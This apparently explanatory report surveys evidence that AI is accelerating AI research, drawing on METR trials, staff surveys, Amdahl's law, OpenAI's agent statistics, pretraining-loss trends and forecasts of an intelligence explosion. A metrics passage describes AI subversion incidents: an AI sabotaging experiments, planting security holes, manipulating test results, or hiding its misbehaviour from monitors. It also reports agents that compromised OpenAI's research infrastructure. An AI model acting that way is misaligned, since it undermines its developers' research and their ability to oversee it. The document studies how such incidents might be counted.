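
The trial is much better evidence about human judgement than about current AI. Becker and colleagues warned that the slowdown might be specific to large, mature projects with strict standards, worked on by developers who knew the projects well. They also warned that later models might speed up the same people.

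### Why the trial became harder to repeat

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI now shortened tasks by 18 percent for the returning developers and by 4 percent for the new ones. Both confidence intervals included a small slowdown. METR thought the true speed-up was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

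Some developers refused to take part in METR's study. Between 30 and 50 percent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made these problems worse.

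Holding back a few tasks from a trial can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand, and AI can do three of them in 12 minutes each but doesn't help with the rest. AI then saves 27 percent of the total time. If the developer submits only the other seven, the trial will show no saving. The first trial had a milder version of this problem. One participant, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, admitted to withholding tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

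*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* reweighted the data to explore how much such choices might matter. The resulting speed-ups ranged from about 5 to 25 percent depending on the context, under assumptions deliberately chosen to favour high figures.

Timing tasks had also become harder, because a developer who starts an agent and works on something else while it runs has no obvious way to divide the time between the two jobs. METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments and fixed tasks, but paying people to work without AI costs more as AI becomes more useful.

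### What people say when asked

Surveys are cheaper, and AI companies have relied on them. The table gives some recent results.

| Date | Who answered | Estimated effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Fewer than 20 heavy users at Anthropic | Median 2 times, mean over 3 |
| March 2026 | 130 Anthropic employees | Median 4 times the output |
| February to April 2026 | 349 technical workers, surveyed by METR | Median 3 times the speed, 1.4 to 2 times the value |
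| October 2026 | Anthropic staff, voting with emoji in Slack | Average of about 12 times the speed |

The first result comes from the document Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.5. On LessWrong, wunan quoted the researcher Hjalmar Wijk as suspecting that the figures were inflated. The Decoder reports that Anthropic also thought the true figure in March was a little below 4.

A figure like "4 times more productive" can mean several things. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests a strict interpretation, in which the company would be equally happy with its AI or with no AI and technical staff who worked at a speed factor of 4, doing four hours' work in every hour, including thinking and meetings. Redwood Research considered it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were that useful.

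METR (2026) tried to separate speed from value in its survey of 349 people. One question asked how long it would have taken, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. Another asked how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would need to hire as a replacement. Respondents gave lower answers to these questions than when asked about speed. METR had expected this, because people use AI to do things they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might take an hour to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken days by hand, but the project may hardly need it.

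Even the estimates of value may be too high. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. The survey was also unrepresentative, because only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied.

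METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for using a staff survey in its February risk report. It objected to the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions, and concluded that the answers provided little evidence about the level of risk.

The October poll can be compared with a measure of the company's output from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the team concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that the estimate falls to 1.4 times if it includes models from other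 companies. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion properly.

Anthropic's official estimate was much closer to METR's than the staff poll was. In August the company said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, and Brinsa reports that a private document gave its central estimate as just under 2x. METR drew partly on figures from the same document, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the two estimates were independent.

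### From faster tasks to faster research

The gap between 12 and 2 doesn't necessarily mean that the staff were wrong about their own work. If AI speeds up a share *f* of a job by a factor of *k* and leaves the rest alone, the whole job speeds up by

1/(1 − *f* + *f*/*k*)

The parts of a process that don't speed up limit how much faster the whole can go, which computer engineers call Amdahl's law. If the staff's work took 55 percent of the time needed to improve a model, and the rest went to things that didn't speed up, such as training runs, then making the staff's work 12 times as fast would double the overall pace.

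A single researcher can also give very different correct answers, depending on whether they describe their coding or the whole project. Suppose a project takes 20 working days, with 8 days of coding and 12 of reading, choosing experiments, waiting for results and discussing them. If AI makes coding ten times as fast, the project takes 0.8 + 12 = 12.8 days, so it is 1.6 times as fast. Even instant coding would only make it 1.7 times as fast.

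Now suppose the researcher can't start the next project until the following month, and spends the spare 7.2 days coding dashboards and other extras. This extra work would have taken 72 days by hand, but is only as valuable as two days of ordinary work.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How much faster is your coding? | 10 times |
| How much more code do you write? | 10 times |
| How much longer would this month's tasks have taken by hand? | 4.6 times |
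| How much faster could you finish the original project? | 1.6 times |
| How much more valuable is your month's work? | 1.1 times |

METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys have the third question in mind, which counts every extra piece of work as the full time it would have taken by hand.

The amount of code has the same weakness. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that the increase still implies a substantial gain. In all the standard economic models he tried, Anthropic's researchers are more than twice as productive if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree.

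To see why the models give this result, suppose coding used to take half of everyone's time, and every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions. Instant coding would then only double code output, because the other work would fill the whole day. An eightfold rise means staff must be writing code for purposes they used to skip. If they spend their time well, that code should be worth something. A reader of Kwa's note pointed out that this assumes nobody writes wasteful code, such as the dashboards in the example.

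Code can also look finished before it is. In a March 2026 study included in METR's *Notes*, project maintainers would have rejected about half of the coding solutions by recent AI agents that had passed a benchmark's automatic tests. A developer who counts the job as done when the tests pass will leave out the time needed to fix the code that would be rejected.

Faster coding may still change research in ways that Amdahl's law does not cover. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that they now try far more ideas. If some of these ideas work, the gain could be larger than the time saved. Another employee thought that hiring was probably the biggest reason for the company's faster progress. METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up by October, but the staff had no consensus.

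### What researchers expected of their own field

Many AI researchers already suspected that the slow steps would matter most. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had done so before, nine were academics, and the other five came from industry and nonprofits.

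Seventeen interviewees described a similar path, in which AI starts by assisting programmers, then takes on parts of research projects, and eventually carries out whole projects alone. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI systems could improve themselves recursively, although 16 interviews included technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. Eleven people mentioned limited computing power, and five mentioned limited data.

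Fifteen distinguished carrying out research from deciding what is worth trying, and often expected the second to be harder for AI. Two thought the difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, since a model can already generate plenty of ideas. In the example above, they expected the 8 days to shrink long before the 12.

The researchers disagreed mainly over how clear the path is. Those at the leading companies mostly expected steady improvements to be enough, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require new ideas. One company researcher relied on METR's time horizon, which he believed was doubling every four months. He thought AI might need another five doublings, or 20 months, to handle tasks that take a person 40 hours.

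Each group could explain why the other might be wrong. One company researcher said his colleagues had watched one sceptical argument after another fail, and another found academics less aware of the issue than many members of the public. One academic said that colleagues who bring up an intelligence explosion risk being thought crackpots. Sceptics replied that the companies attract believers and have to impress investors. METR's trial gives the sceptics some support, since it shows that people can use a tool every day and still misjudge its effect on their work. But the company researchers were also talking about models that others hadn't seen, and direct experience is a better guide to what a model can do than to how much time it saves.

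Field and colleagues did not choose their participants at random. They invited 182 researchers, and those who accepted may have been unusually interested in the subject. The interviews also predate the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic.

### Two forecasts from the same evidence

By November 2026, well-informed people had much more evidence and still disagreed. Earlier that year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

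Patel cites METR's assessment of Anthropic and company figures on how much research AI already does. He gives most weight to mathematics, where in about three years AI went from failing to add four-digit numbers reliably to solving the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. Ord had objected that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that AI solved Navier–Stokes without that ability. He also thinks AI companies need it less than mathematicians do, because a mathematician wants to understand why something is true, while a company mainly wants to know whether a new method trains a better model, and can find out by trying it.

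In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040. Patel's date is for a different milestone, so the gap between the two dates doesn't measure how far he and Erdil disagree. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, puts the chance of such an explosion at more than 50 percent.

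Erdil expects that by next year AI will beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. But he doubts that better software could keep the feedback loop going through many powers of ten if the supply of chips and real-world data stayed fixed. Whitfill and Wu got two opposite answers to this question.

Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that their probabilities are not very far apart. Erdil's 20 percent is odds of one to four, so evidence four times as likely in a world heading for an explosion as in one that isn't would raise it to 50 percent.

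People who see less of AI research can reach a different conclusion. In Patel (2026), *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, a reader called Jim says he uses AI "in and day out" in a real job and sees nothing like what Patel describes. Patel agrees that current models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive at work. Jim and Patel could both be right, since AI research may be speeding up much more than most other jobs.

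### Were the earlier forecasts mistaken?

METR's findings led many people to shorten their forecasts. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought this was wise, but argued that anyone who needed a major revision must have made an earlier mistake. He noted that Ryan Greenblatt, who devised the SlowCorp comparison, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

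A large revision doesn't by itself prove a mistake. A well-calibrated forecaster who gives an event a 10 percent chance and updates correctly should sometimes see evidence that raises it to 50 percent, but at most one time in five. Counting how many people changed their minds doesn't help show a mistake either, because they were all reacting to the same report.

A better test is whether the evidence was available earlier, and some of it wasn't. Mowshowitz grants that anyone looking only at public models could have seen a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. The scores of unreleased models made that explanation much harder to defend, but outsiders learned about them only in November. However, six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5, so a reader who still expected 1.3 had missed or discounted it.

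Patel seems to have changed his mind for both reasons. Nobody could have cited the Navier–Stokes proof in the spring, but his argument that AI companies can test new methods simply by trying them was just as true then, and he could have given it more weight.

Surveying people again later would only partly test their judgment. METR hopes to repeat its survey with the same participants, whose median forecast was that AI would make their work 2.5 times as valuable by March 2027. If they then report 2.5, their forecasts will match their later impressions, but both could still be wrong. Developers in the 2025 trial forecast a 24 percent speedup and later estimated 20 percent, although AI had slowed them down.

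## Which measurements inside AI companies could reveal an acceleration?

Surveys record what researchers believe about their own speed, but AI companies also hold records that don't depend on anyone's impressions, such as payrolls, computing bills and logs of what their AI agents did. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics. Seven draw on such records, five come from experiments on AI models, and two are surveys. Together they would track how much AI research AI systems do, how fast AI improves, and whether people can still oversee the work.

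### Spending, working time and sabotage

The capital share of research spending is the fraction of a company's research and development spending that goes to computing. If a company spends $6 billion on computing and $2 billion on salaries and other costs, its capital share is 75 percent. As AI systems take over people's work, money should move from salaries to computing, and the share should rise.

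But the share would also rise, to 90 percent, if the company tripled its computing to train a larger model without automating anything. More expensive chips or wasted computing would also raise it. The share could even fall during real automation. Chan and colleagues expect human researchers to become more valuable until AI can do the whole job, so companies might bid up their salaries. A shift in computing use towards running the company's own research agents suggests automation, while a shift towards training runs doesn't.

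Chan and colleagues suggest measuring how researchers spend their time with software that uses AI to classify what is on each researcher's screen. The categories would include writing code, designing experiments, instructing an AI assistant and checking its output. A shift from doing the work to directing and checking it would be strong evidence of automation. The same data could also be used to estimate the share of a job that AI speeds up, which is an input to Amdahl's law that people usually guess.

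However, shares of time can stay the same while output changes enormously. If a researcher who spends 40 percent of the week coding becomes ten times as fast at it and uses the saved hours to write more code, the share is still 40 percent. The software would also miss thinking done away from the screen. And if people spend less time checking AI output, the output may have improved, or they may be checking it less carefully.

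In an AI subversion incident, an AI system tries to undermine the company's real research, for example by sabotaging an experiment, planting a security hole in code or manipulating test results. For each incident, the company would record what the system tried to do, how staff found out, how much harm it did or could have done, and whether it seemed deliberate. More incidents would mean that the research needs more oversight, but wouldn't show directly that it was going faster.

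The count also depends on how much work agents do and how closely anyone watches them. If agents do three times as much work and misbehave at the same rate, incidents triple. Better monitoring can raise the count even as behaviour improves, and a model that hides its misbehaviour well can lower it. Incidents per thousand hours of agent work, with monitoring unchanged, would be easier to interpret.

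Such incidents can slow research down. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company discovered in July that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down part of its training system and, for two weeks, paused reinforcement learning (the stage in which models learn from trial and error) on the latest models it planned to release.

The table gives some of the other metrics.

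| Metric | What a change could mean | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Number of researchers | A fall suggests that AI is replacing them | Funding and strategy also affect hiring, and numbers may grow until AI can do the last human tasks |
| Computing needed to reach a fixed test score | A faster fall suggests better algorithms or data | The best achievable score may not be rising |
| Defects in AI-generated work | A rise, with the same amount of checking, means the work needs more oversight | Checks designed for human errors may miss AI errors |
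| Actions AI may take without approval | A longer list suggests more automation | Staff may grant exceptions freely or approve requests without reading them |
| AI's part in major decisions | A larger part suggests that AI is starting to steer research | Staff may play it down to protect their reputations |

The second row is the most direct measure of progress in software, but the result can depend on the size of the training run. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older kind of network in small training runs, and 26 times as efficient in runs that used 30 times as much computing. A company that scaled up between two measurements could therefore record a large gain in efficiency without discovering anything new. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software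 intelligence explosion?*, expects the distortion to be small, because companies probably measure progress every few months, before the scale has changed much.

All measures of automation track research speed poorly when automation is nearly complete. If AI does 95 percent of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, research goes 20 times as fast. At 99 percent it goes 100 times as fast, so research would speed up fivefold while the measure rose by only four percentage points. Chan and colleagues warn about this, and add that many of their metrics detect automation only after it has happened.

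Outside reviews take longer still. On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold by 15 July, almost four months earlier. If research had doubled in speed, those months would have brought as much progress as seven or eight months at the old rate.

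### What OpenAI has counted

OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026, agents in its research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, or roughly one agent running around the clock for each person at work. Until June, the agents' total running time had been less than the humans' total working time. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000.

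These figures measure how much agents are used, and an agent can run all night without achieving anything. Other records measure research more directly. In August, the number of experiments per researcher, among those who ran any, was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, although the company also had much more computing power by then. Researchers posted fewer requests for technical help in a main internal channel, and one team stopped holding regular help sessions because so few people came. The drop in requests and attendance is useful evidence because nobody was avoiding asking colleagues for help in order to make AI look good. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning, which suggests that people were still choosing the direction of the research.

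OpenAI has also estimated how often agents succeed at the tasks researchers give them. It grouped the tasks by how long they would take a person, used an AI classifier to judge the results, and left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. But in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone still had to step in at least once.

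Doubling agents' success rate wouldn't necessarily double productivity. Suppose agents complete 20 out of 100 tasks without help in one month, and 40 out of 100 a few months later. People now have to finish 60 tasks instead of 80. If a failed attempt saves no time and checking a success takes none, human work falls by only a quarter.

The success rate also depends on which tasks people give the agents. Suppose agents succeed at 80 percent of tasks that involve monitoring training runs, but at only 20 percent of difficult coding tasks. With equal numbers of each, the overall rate is 50 percent. With three monitoring tasks for every coding task, it is 65 percent, even if the agents haven't improved at either. Researchers may also have assigned harder tasks as agents got better, in which case the figures understate the improvement. Repeating a fixed set of tasks every few months would separate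 changes in the agents' ability from changes in the tasks they are given.

Chan and colleagues point out that most existing tests of this kind cover software engineering. These tests provide much less evidence about how well AI can decide what is worth trying, a skill that many of the researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues expected AI to find harder. Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, sometimes more accurately than human experts. But a researcher also has to come up with ideas worth comparing.

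### A sudden fall in prediction error

The most striking data come from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge quantity of text. The model's pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. If the model gives the correct next token a probability *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*, and its overall loss is the average over all tokens. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a loss of about 0.69.

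In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of 13 of the company's models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on a fixed sample of the company's code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) plots each loss against the model's release date and fits two straight lines that meet at a break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast.

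The factor of seven is uncertain because few of the 13 models came out after the break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR gets a factor from four to ten, depending on how it fits the trend. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham left out an unreleased OpenAI model that has an even lower loss.

Scaling laws would have led people to expect the opposite. These are formulas, fitted to past training runs, that predict a model's loss from the amount of computing used to train it. A common form is

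*L* = *E* + *A*/*C*^α

where *L* is the loss, *C* is the computing, and *E*, *A* and α are constants. *E* is the loss that no model can avoid, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Every doubling of computing cuts the rest, *L* − *E*, by the same percentage. Suppose the avoidable loss starts at 0.50 and computing grows fast enough to cut it by 10 percent a year. Loss then falls by 0.050 in the first year, 0.045 in the second and 0.041 in the third. With steady growth in computing, progress measured this way should slow down.

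For the formula to produce a sevenfold speed-up, computing would have to double at least seven times as often as before, counting better algorithms as extra computing. A company that had been doubling its computing once a year would need at least seven doublings a year, a 128-fold increase.

### What else could explain the fall?

AI systems that help with research could have caused such a jump by finding better algorithms. *gw's Shortform* (2026), posted on LessWrong, offers a simpler explanation. OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. It then solved the problem in early 2026, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and trained a series of larger models on chips that it already had. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, similarly described a model from around March as the combined result of two years of research. If computing stays constant and then catches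 up, the scaling formula gives a flat line followed by a steep one, even if the pace of research doesn't change.

The individual scores fit this account fairly well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The exception was GPT-4.5, an unusually large model, which scored about as well as the much newer GPT-5.5. Part of the fall in 2026 therefore took OpenAI back to a level it had already reached with a bigger model. Loss fell by an average of 0.04 to 0.05 a year from 2022 to late 2026, about twice the rate before the break. On gw's account, the fall should slow once OpenAI has used up its backlog of ideas and chips, whereas it should continue if AI research automation is responsible.

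Better training data could also lower the loss. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using every combination of methods and public data from different years between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Patel and Han compared the models on question-answering tests, because loss on a fixed text isn't a fair comparison between models trained on different data. OpenAI's test has this problem, because if a company added more code to its training data, its models would get better at predicting OpenAI's code even if they didn't improve at anything else.

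The measurement may also be flawed. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, and loss per token goes up. Unless OpenAI corrected for this, the change would hide some of the progress before 2026 and exaggerate the contrast with what followed. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits the test sample is small.

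Anthropic's loss curve helps to test these explanations. The company's chief science officer published it on 4 December in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to Techkoll, METR thinks that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. This supports gw's view that much of OpenAI's jump was peculiar to OpenAI, but it is also consistent with a smaller acceleration at both companies.

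### When indicators disagree

Pretraining loss doesn't measure the effect of anything done to a model afterwards, including the reinforcement learning that teaches it to reason. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models with roughly the same loss. GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score.

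Someone who watched only OpenAI's loss would therefore have missed the last big acceleration. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the index began to rise 90 percent faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived. OpenAI's loss was almost flat throughout that period. In 2026 OpenAI's loss did show a break, but Techkoll reports no matching break in this index or in a similar one from METR.

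Three METR researchers have suggested a reason. Models differ in how much they gain from writing out more text before they answer, and improvement in this skill can raise benchmark scores even when loss barely changes. OpenAI's recent models may have gained more from pretraining and less from this skill, so the index rose at its usual pace. If so, each indicator correctly measured one source of progress and left out another.

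METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as before is based on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a measured speed-up of 1.9 times since October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give between 1.1 and 2.9. Lorica adds that METR is confident faster growth in computing isn't the cause.

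The blogger nostalgebraist proposes another cause in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong page begun in 2024. The overall index sped up in 2024 because OpenAI's models began improving faster, while Anthropic's kept their old pace. Anthropic's models sped up in late 2025, also about twofold. Nobody credited coding agents with the first speedup, because agents were not yet good enough. The second may have come from the same improvement in reasoning training, reaching Anthropic a year later. Progress at the leading edge has doubled in speed only once since early 2024.

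METR attributes most of the current speed-up to AI, but Anthropic redacted the reasons, so outsiders can't weigh them against this objection. Future scores could help, because a late switch to reasoning training would explain one change of pace but not a second.

### From one company's research to a forecast

Even a twofold speed-up would require a much larger change in the researchers' own productivity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's figure in three steps:

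1. Progress comes from more computing as well as better software. If computing grows at its old pace and overall progress doubles, software must be improving about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses 2 to 3.
2. Better software takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, in the sense that progress is proportional to the square root of each, then labour must rise by the square of 2 to 3, or 4 to 9 times.
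3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour needed to keep up the new pace grows. After several months, it may be about 10 times the old amount.

Cotra compares this to a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for every day outside. AI would have given Anthropic's researchers an effective speed factor of 10, in the terms used for sped-up minds, although they still think at ordinary speed. Hiring ten times as many people wouldn't have the same effect, because large teams waste effort. The figure is close to the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported in October, but that poll was informal, and Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain.

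The result is also sensitive to the starting figure. If Anthropic's progress is 1.4 times as fast, which is METR's estimate when it includes other companies' models, then under the same assumptions software progress would be 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast. The second step would then need only about three times the old amount of labour.

Cotra writes that if the acceleration feeds on itself, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That is much sooner than most outside researchers' projections, including the one in *AI 2027*. Mowshowitz puts the current pace several months ahead of that scenario.

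The extrapolation to such an early date depends on the speed-up growing as the AI improves. A constant speed-up of two would only halve the remaining time, so a milestone ten years away would take five. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But one year of data from one company can't establish that the speed-up will keep growing, and if nostalgebraist is right, it hasn't started to grow.

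### Progress per month and progress per unit of effort

Cotra's third step also affects how to read every other indicator. For example, a company with 1,000 researchers might double its software's efficiency every 12 months, so each doubling takes 1,000 researcher-years. If AI systems then add the equivalent of 9,000 more researchers and a doubling still takes 1,000 researcher-years, one arrives about every five weeks. Progress per month has risen tenfold, but progress per researcher-year hasn't changed, so a chart of only the latter would stay flat through the start of an intelligence explosion.

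In practice each doubling would probably take more work than the last. The following table uses invented figures in which labour grows faster than the work needed.

| Labour available (researchers or equivalent) | Researcher-years per doubling | Time per doubling | Progress per researcher-year | Progress per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 12 months | 1 | 1 |
| 4,000 | 2,000 | 6 months | 1/2 | 2 |
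| 20,000 | 5,000 | 3 months | 1/5 | 4 |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 5 weeks | 1/10 | 10 |

Research is advancing ten times as fast by the calendar, but each advance takes ten times as much labour. An AI system that counted its own work would therefore report that ideas were running out. An insider's clock differs from an outsider's in the same way, except that the inside measure here is the labour of a whole workforce rather than the speed of one mind.

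This could easily happen with real data, such as OpenAI's. In mid-August, its research organisation had 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, or 4.1 workdays in total. If agents had doubled the speed of research there, progress per workday, counting both humans and agents, was about half what it would have been without them.

The indicators companies now publish use different denominators. METR's trends in loss and capability are rates per calendar year, so they would show an acceleration whatever its cause. OpenAI's success rates are shares of tasks, so they would be the same whether agents attempted a hundred tasks a day or a million. Measuring how much work agents are doing also requires the number of tasks.

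Calendar rates are the ones to watch for signs that an acceleration has started, but they are poor evidence of whether it will last, because a company can speed up for a while by hiring people and buying chips. To judge whether it will last, one needs the first two columns of the table. Doublings keep getting shorter as long as labour grows faster than the work needed for each doubling. If AI labour stopped growing at 20,000 while the work per doubling continued to rise to 10,000 researcher-years, the next doubling would take six months instead of five weeks.

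Only the companies have the data for those columns, and even they would struggle to keep the unit of labour constant. A day's work by an agent in October may be worth several by its predecessor in March, so a count of agent-workdays can understate how fast AI labour is growing. Chan and colleagues propose tracking the computing that companies use to run agents internally, but this can understate growth for the same reason. They also propose experiments that compare agents with people on the same tasks. The results could be used to convert agent-workdays into human ones, as long as people can still do the tasks.

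## How much warning would public statistics and disclosures give?

A handful of companies hold the best records of AI research. Everyone else depends on what those companies disclose and on official statistics, which register AI only once it has spread through the economy. In an explosion that lasted months, both could arrive too late to be useful.

### Why economic output could move late

Many people define an AI takeoff by its effect on economic output. On a popular definition from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles within four years before it first doubles within one. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, argued that output is the wrong thing to watch. He cared about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Better AI could cause both faster growth and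 a point of no return, but the delay before each might differ. He compared predicting AI from output to predicting fossil fuel use from the world's temperature.

Kokotajlo gave several reasons why growth might come second. Speeding up the whole economy means designing products, testing them, building factories and competing with established firms, which could take years. Power can change hands faster, as when Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. An AI system that costs a million dollars a day to run could advise a political faction but would be far too expensive to replace ordinary workers. Rival governments might also keep their best systems off the market. And if research moved fast enough, much more powerful systems would exist before the older ones had spread widely. Growth could then jump from 3 percent a year to 300 percent, with no period of 30 percent growth in between.

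As a historical precedent, Kokotajlo pointed out that European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, but growth in world output didn't pick up much until around 1850. A reader of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that growth was already speeding up by 1700, when world population was growing at 0.18 percent a year, twice its earlier rate. The reader also preferred figures for individual countries. Kokotajlo agreed that the most advanced country's GDP is a better measure than the world's, but thought most of his argument still held.

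Christiano wasn't persuaded either. According to Kokotajlo's later review of his own post, Christiano expected AI products to take much less time to develop than earlier products did. He thought companies could then put each generation to work months or years before a substantially better one existed, and that the effect would be visible in economic growth.

So far, AI has spread more slowly than it has improved. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reports that the share of American working hours involving generative AI rose from 4.1 percent in late 2024 to only 5.7 percent in mid-2025. Use has probably grown considerably since then. But Christiano's reply holds only for AI that companies sell. National accounts generally value a company's in-house research at cost, so if AI doubles the speed of that research for the same money,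 GDP stays the same.

The early stages would also be hard to see in national growth figures. Suppose AI-run businesses make up 0.1 percent of the economy and double in size every year. They would add 0.1 percentage points to growth in the first year, then 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 in the next three. National growth often varies by more than that from one year to the next, so four doublings could pass unnoticed in the total. After six more, these businesses would be as large as the rest of the economy. If they doubled every month instead, they would reach that size in ten months.

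Some researchers have therefore looked for a measure that doesn't depend on sales. In a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson based his measure on the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily perform. It would change earlier than GDP, but it depends on someone's judgment of what AI could do, whereas GDP mostly adds up what people paid.

### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the economist William Nordhaus looked for earlier signs in economic data. He reasoned that cheap computing alone can't cause explosive growth, because people also need food, energy and labour. The outcome depends on how easily "information capital", such as computers and software, can replace these other inputs. If the elasticity of substitution is above 1, information capital makes up a growing share of production and growth keeps accelerating. If it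 is below 1, the scarce inputs hold growth back however cheap computing becomes.

He ran a simulation in which the elasticity was 1.25 and capital improved by 10 percent a year. Growth rose past the top of his chart after about 70 years. When it passed 20 percent a year, his threshold for a singularity, the owners of capital were receiving about 80 percent of national income.

Nordhaus then tested six predictions on US data. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now updates three of those tests monthly. The table compares his results with the lab's July 2026 ratings from *Tracking the economic singularity*.

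| What should happen before a singularity | What Nordhaus found | Rating in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour easily (elasticity above 1) | Ambiguous: close to 1 | Dropped: hard to measure regularly |
| Productivity growth rises | No: it peaked in the 1950s | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income rises | Yes, by about half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Strong evidence |
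| The ratio of capital to output rises ever faster | No: it was falling slowly | Dropped: it could move either way |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Yes, but slowly | Mild to strong evidence |
| Official figures miss a growing part of productivity growth | No sign of it in industries outside IT | Dropped: no regular data |

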